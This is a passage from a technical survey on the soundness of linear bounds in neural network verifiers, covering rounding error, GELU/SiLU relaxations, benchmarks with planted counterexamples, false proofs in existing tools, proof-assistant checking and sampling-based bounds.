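Methods that return a single line could work with this kind of splitting. Each new part needs one pair of lines for a one-input activation function. At LinSyn's speed, 10,000 parts would add about half a minute. Tuning is the greater obstacle because it changes the slopes of thousands of neurons at every step.

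CLIPPER, the 2026 verifier by Akinwande and colleagues for networks that control physical systems, joins the controller and the equations of motion for all time steps into one graph. It can split the range of a physical quantity, such as a vehicle's heading, at any step. For each part, it recomputes the possible states at all later steps, which gives narrower intervals but requires new linear bounds for every nonlinear function that follows. The grid enclosures keep this computation manageable because CLIPPER can reuse the grid points inside a smaller region. It splits each range at the grid line nearest the midpoint.

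Splitting at later steps gave final sets of states 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial states, with 96 parts in each case, but took 15% to 25% longer. CLIPPER can also split neurons, but it did not do so on any of the 12 problems in a 2025 competition. The controllers are small, and most of the looseness comes from the equations of motion. In one vehicle controller with 500 ReLU neurons, only seven had input intervals containing zero, so the other 493 needed no approximation.

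For the same vehicle, Akinwande and colleagues compared their enclosures with decomposition, using 50 gradient steps and no splitting. Decomposition gave a set of states 3.3 times smaller in volume, or about a quarter narrower in each of the four dimensions, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Decomposition is tighter here, unlike for SiLU, probably because the main nonlinear terms are products of the speed and the sine or cosine of the heading, which depend on separate variables. The comparison does not show whether spending the extra 76 seconds on splitting would have tightened the bounds more.

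## What each soundness check guarantees

Every method for producing linear bounds depends on something that the method itself does not check:

| Approach | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|
| Hand derivation | the expert's proof, and the code for its cases and tangent searches |
| Decomposition | the rule for each elementary operation, and the code that composes the rules |
| LinSyn | dReal, including its interval version of each operation |
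| SOL | the constants L₁ and L₂, and the code that computes each cell's required gap |
| Example-guided rule | IbexOpt, and the code that evaluates the rule |
| ProveSound | Z3, the encoding of the rule as a formula, and the verifier's own version of the rule |

All of them also need correct input intervals and correct code for bound propagation.

A wrong sine rule in dReal could make LinSyn's bounds unsound for every function that contains a sine, while a wrong constant in SOL affects one function. A mistake in hand-written code may affect only some intervals. For example, the finer GELU rule that Kern and colleagues derived for encrypted networks uses the chord as the upper line in some cases and the lower line in others. If a programmer confused the two in one case, tests on intervals from the other cases would not reveal the mistake.

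LinSyn reduces what the user has to trust by checking the finished linear bound with dReal. *Certified but Private* takes the same approach with CROWN's tangent search. Its zero-knowledge proof covers the finished bounds, so the search doesn't have to be correct.

### Rounding the coefficients

These proofs are about real numbers, but a program stores a line's slope and intercept as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs with either 32-bit or 64-bit numbers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.0000001 apart just above 1 and 0.0000019 apart just above 16. The second gap is larger than LinSyn's padding of 0.0000012.

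Rounding to 32-bit numbers can make a proven line unsound. SiLU is concave on [3, 32], so its best lower line there is the chord, with a slope of about 1.0049061. LinSyn would lower the chord by its padding, and dReal would confirm that the lowered line is sound. The nearest 32-bit number to the slope is too large by 0.000000053, which raises the line by 0.0000017 at x = 32. The stored line is then about 0.0000005 above SiLU at that point.

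The lines for SiLU on [−2, 2] don't have this problem. A computer stores 0.5 exactly, and 0.7616 exceeds the smallest sound intercept by about 100 times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers.

The simplest remedy is more padding. With padding of 0.00001, the stored lines stay sound on any interval within ±32, as long as the slopes are below 2 and the intercepts below 64 in absolute value. On [−2, 2] this adds less than 0.0001 to an area of 3.05. Another remedy is to use 64-bit numbers, which are about 4·10⁻¹⁵ apart near 16, so LinSyn's original padding is more than enough.

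A program can also round each coefficient in the safe direction. *Rigorous Linear Overestimators and Underestimators*, by Hongthong and Kearfott, works this out for global optimisation, where programs also replace nonlinear functions by lines and often ignore rounding. Rounding both coefficients of an upper line up is safe only where x is positive, because a larger slope lowers the line where x is negative. If the interval contains zero, the program can round the slope up and raise the intercept enough to offset the drop at the left end. On [3, 32], the lower line needs both coefficients rounded down, which lowers it by about 0.000002 at x = 32.

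Hongthong and Kearfott also deal with inexact tangent points. For odd powers such as x³, they approximate the tangent point, use interval arithmetic to find a small range that is certain to contain it, and choose a safe line from that range. The same technique would suit the tangent search for GELU, where a tangent point too far to the left makes the line unsound.

Rounding outward is harder in the rest of the verifier, which adds and multiplies millions of numbers. Tsao and Talbot explain in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that IBEX, the solver family that includes IbexOpt, rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. PyTorch doesn't let a program choose the rounding direction. The verifier PyRAT therefore guarantees correct rounding only on ordinary processors, where switching directions is slow. In Tsao and Talbot's test, PyRAT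 with correct rounding solved one of nine small problems, with five minutes allowed for each.

### The formula that the network computes

The tanh approximation of GELU and the exact version differ enough that a line proven sound for one can be unsound for the other. On [2.7, 4], for example, both are concave, so the best lower line is the chord. At x = 2.7, the approximation's chord is about 0.0005 above the exact function, a gap about a thousand times the rounding error on [3, 32].

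A verifier that doesn't know which version a network uses could cover both. This requires proving once that the two versions never differ by more than 0.0005, then moving every line outward by that amount. On [−2, 2], the shift adds only 0.004 to the area between the lines, which is 3.82.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the problem. A network usually passes from PyTorch through an exchange format before it reaches the verifier, and each conversion can change what the network computes. The TorchLean library instead runs and verifies a single definition of the network. Its proof about GELU's derivative covers the tanh approximation, so even with a machine-checked theorem about "GELU", readers need to check which definition it uses.

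### Rounding in the deployed network

The network itself also rounds at every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that verifiers prove properties of an ideal network that computes with real numbers, whereas users run one that computes in floating point. The order of additions alone can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 if the computer adds from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. If it combines the two large numbers first, the result is 1.

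Outward rounding does not account for differences in the order of operations. If a sum contains large numbers that cancel, a verifier that combines them first can get the range [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that another order can produce. On a GPU, the order can vary from run to run. Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on the number format or the order of operations, and none of the verifiers they tested bounded these networks correctly.

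Ordinary networks are much less sensitive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests a certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. The certifier has a formal correctness proof and calculates with exact fractions, but the proof assumes that the network uses real numbers. On three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about 0.000002 or less. A search through ordinary 8-bit images at the usual perturbation sizes found none.

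Murray then modified the networks by adding large constants that cancel in real arithmetic but leave rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. Of the 9,549 test images still certified as robust, the search found counterexamples for 24. On the CIFAR-10 network, it found counterexamples for 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. So rounding is mainly a concern when whoever supplies the network may want to deceive the verifier.

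To account for rounding error, Murray calculates how far it can move the outputs and requires a correspondingly larger margin. Most of the networks tested lose few certificates as a result. GPUPoly, a verifier that also accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of the five image classifiers when it used 32-bit numbers.

The theory does not yet cover sigmoid, tanh, SiLU or GELU, because computing them involves rounding. For linear bounds, the shift could absorb this error. If a library's SiLU is always within 0.000001 of the exact value, lines moved outward by 0.000001 also enclose the computed values. Someone would have to prove that accuracy for the library and device used, and rounding in the linear layers would still need separate treatment.

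### False proofs from existing verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding and are hard to notice. If a verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a misclassified input, nobody knows whether the proof is correct. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this in *SoundnessBench* by training networks with known counterexamples.

For each chosen test point, the network was trained to misclassify one random nearby input and to resist attacks everywhere else in the region. Every counterexample that strong attacks could find was then discarded; one of these attacks used 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. The benchmark also contains 260 test points without a planted counterexample, so developers cannot assume that every proof is false.

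Three of the four verifiers reported false proofs:

| Verifier | Network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | average pooling | 9 of 9 |
| NeuralSAT | average pooling | 9 of 9 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | two vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

The errors in the first two rows have the same cause. Both verifiers compute bounds with auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window in an average pooling layer always moves by its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Average pooling is linear, so these bounds should have been exact. auto_LiRPA's developers fixed the mistake with the help of the test cases. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how Marabou used an outside solver, but did not find the exact cause. Neither Marabou's 2024 version nor PyRAT gave false proofs, although that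 version of Marabou no longer supported vision transformers.

For smooth activation functions, the absence of false proofs is weak evidence of soundness. On the tanh networks, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT also failed to prove robustness for any of the 20 test points that had no planted counterexample. A verifier with bounds that loose will not report a false proof even if some of its lines are unsound. The benchmark has no GELU or SiLU networks.

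It can also miss moderate errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately narrowed the ranges that α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use for inputs and hidden neurons. The first false proof appeared only when the ranges were 26% to 50% too narrow, depending on the network. By comparison, the faulty numerical range in GPT-5's GELU rule is about 6% too narrow on [−2, 2].

One published result for the sigmoid also looks wrong. A 2022 paper reports that Marabou verified 96 of 100 digit images on a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, but attacks show that at most 92 can be robust. If both figures refer to the same images, at least four of the 96 proofs are wrong.

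Attacks can hide a verifier's errors as well as expose them, because most verifiers run an attack first and skip the proof if it finds a counterexample. Tsao and Talbot switched the attacks off and ran nine ReLU problems that α,β-CROWN had solved correctly in the 2025 competition. This time, α,β-CROWN gave two false proofs on a CPU and one on a GPU, and PyRAT gave two on a GPU. Tsao and Talbot attribute the false proofs to rounding, but their experiment does not rule out other bugs. Their own solver, JET, rounds outward on both CPUs and GPUs. It gave no wrong answers, but solved only two of the nine problems.

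The annual competition responded to such findings by including a version of SoundnessBench that uses only ReLU networks (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Developers can read in the competition report that every problem in this version has a counterexample, so they could pass the check with a tool that never claims a proof.

In the 2026 competition, a verifier lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a correct one, so one false proof cancelled 15 correct results. The organisers can detect a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for borderline cases. If the network's output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001, the counterexample still receives full points but no longer counts as evidence against a verifier that claimed a proof. The rule protects verifiers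 from unfair penalties, but some false proofs caused by rounding may also go unpenalised.

### Bounds checked by a proof assistant

A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq), uses a small, well-tested program to check every step of a formal proof. TorchLean applies this kind of checking to neural networks. For interval arithmetic, George and colleagues prove that the rule for each operation is sound, then work through a network's graph to prove soundness for the whole network. An outside verifier can also supply the bounds for Lean to check. A bug in that verifier can make the check fail but cannot produce a false theorem.

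Computing linear bounds in Lean gave looser bounds and took longer than using an outside version of α-CROWN. On 30 digit-recognition problems, Lean's own bounds proved 6 in 14 seconds with tuning, while the outside version proved 13 in about 8 seconds. George and colleagues accept the outside results only after Lean has checked the exported bounds. The Lean runs used fast floating-point numbers, which are opaque to Lean's logic, so they did not remove the rounding problem.

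TorchLean includes formal proofs that its derivatives of SiLU and the tanh approximation of GELU are correct. To add linear bounds for a new operation, a user can either prove a general rule or have Lean check the bounds for each case. For SiLU on [−2, 2], the lower line 0.5x should take only a few steps to prove. A rule for all intervals would need the longer argument about chords and tangents.

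Language models may make such proofs easier to write. Murray developed the Rocq proofs with Claude Code and ChatGPT, and personally checked the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. If a model that proposes a bound rule also had to supply a formal proof, the proof assistant would reject the false claim that GELU is monotonic, which passed a manual check. The program that runs must still match the theorem, and Murray's certifier is a separate Python program without a formal proof.

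### Ranges estimated from samples

PT-LiRPA, the method in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025), gives up certainty in exchange for tighter bounds. It runs the network on random inputs from the permitted region, records the smallest and largest value at each hidden neuron, and uses these sampled ranges as input intervals for the linear bounds. LinSyn also starts from samples, but dReal then proves that the line is a valid bound over the whole interval. In PT-LiRPA, a line can be sound on its interval while the neuron's true input lies outside that interval.

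The basic guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of inputs give a neuron a value above the largest one found in 459 independent samples. If more than 1% of inputs gave values above some level, the chance that all 459 samples missed those inputs would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. The guarantee doesn't limit how far values can exceed the sampled maximum.

Estimating an input range from samples can lead to a false proof. Suppose the small SiLU network outputs y = SiLU(z₁) − SiLU(z₂) + 1.72, where z₂ = x₁ − x₂. The maximum of z₂ is 2, reached only at the corner x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 of the input square, and 459 random samples typically reach about 1.88. The upper line for [−1.88, 1.88] is about 0.5x + 0.691, and with it the verifier computes a lower bound of 0.029 for y. But at that corner, y is −0.042. Only about one input in 4,000 gives a negative output, so the false proof is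 consistent with the 99% guarantee.

To address this weakness, Marzari and colleagues also use extreme value statistics to estimate how far the true minimum may lie below the sampled one. The guarantee is still probabilistic, usually with at least 99% confidence. In their tests, PT-LiRPA certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods did.

Part of such a gain may come from ignoring rare inputs, which matter more in images than in the two-input example. If a neuron adds up 784 pixels with equal weights, and each pixel can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to 784ε. Random changes mostly cancel, though, so the largest change among 459 samples is typically only about 50ε. An attacker would change every pixel in the same direction. Marzari and colleagues present their method as a complement to formal verification for problems where formal methods give no answer.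 Its certificates are more useful against random noise than against an attacker.
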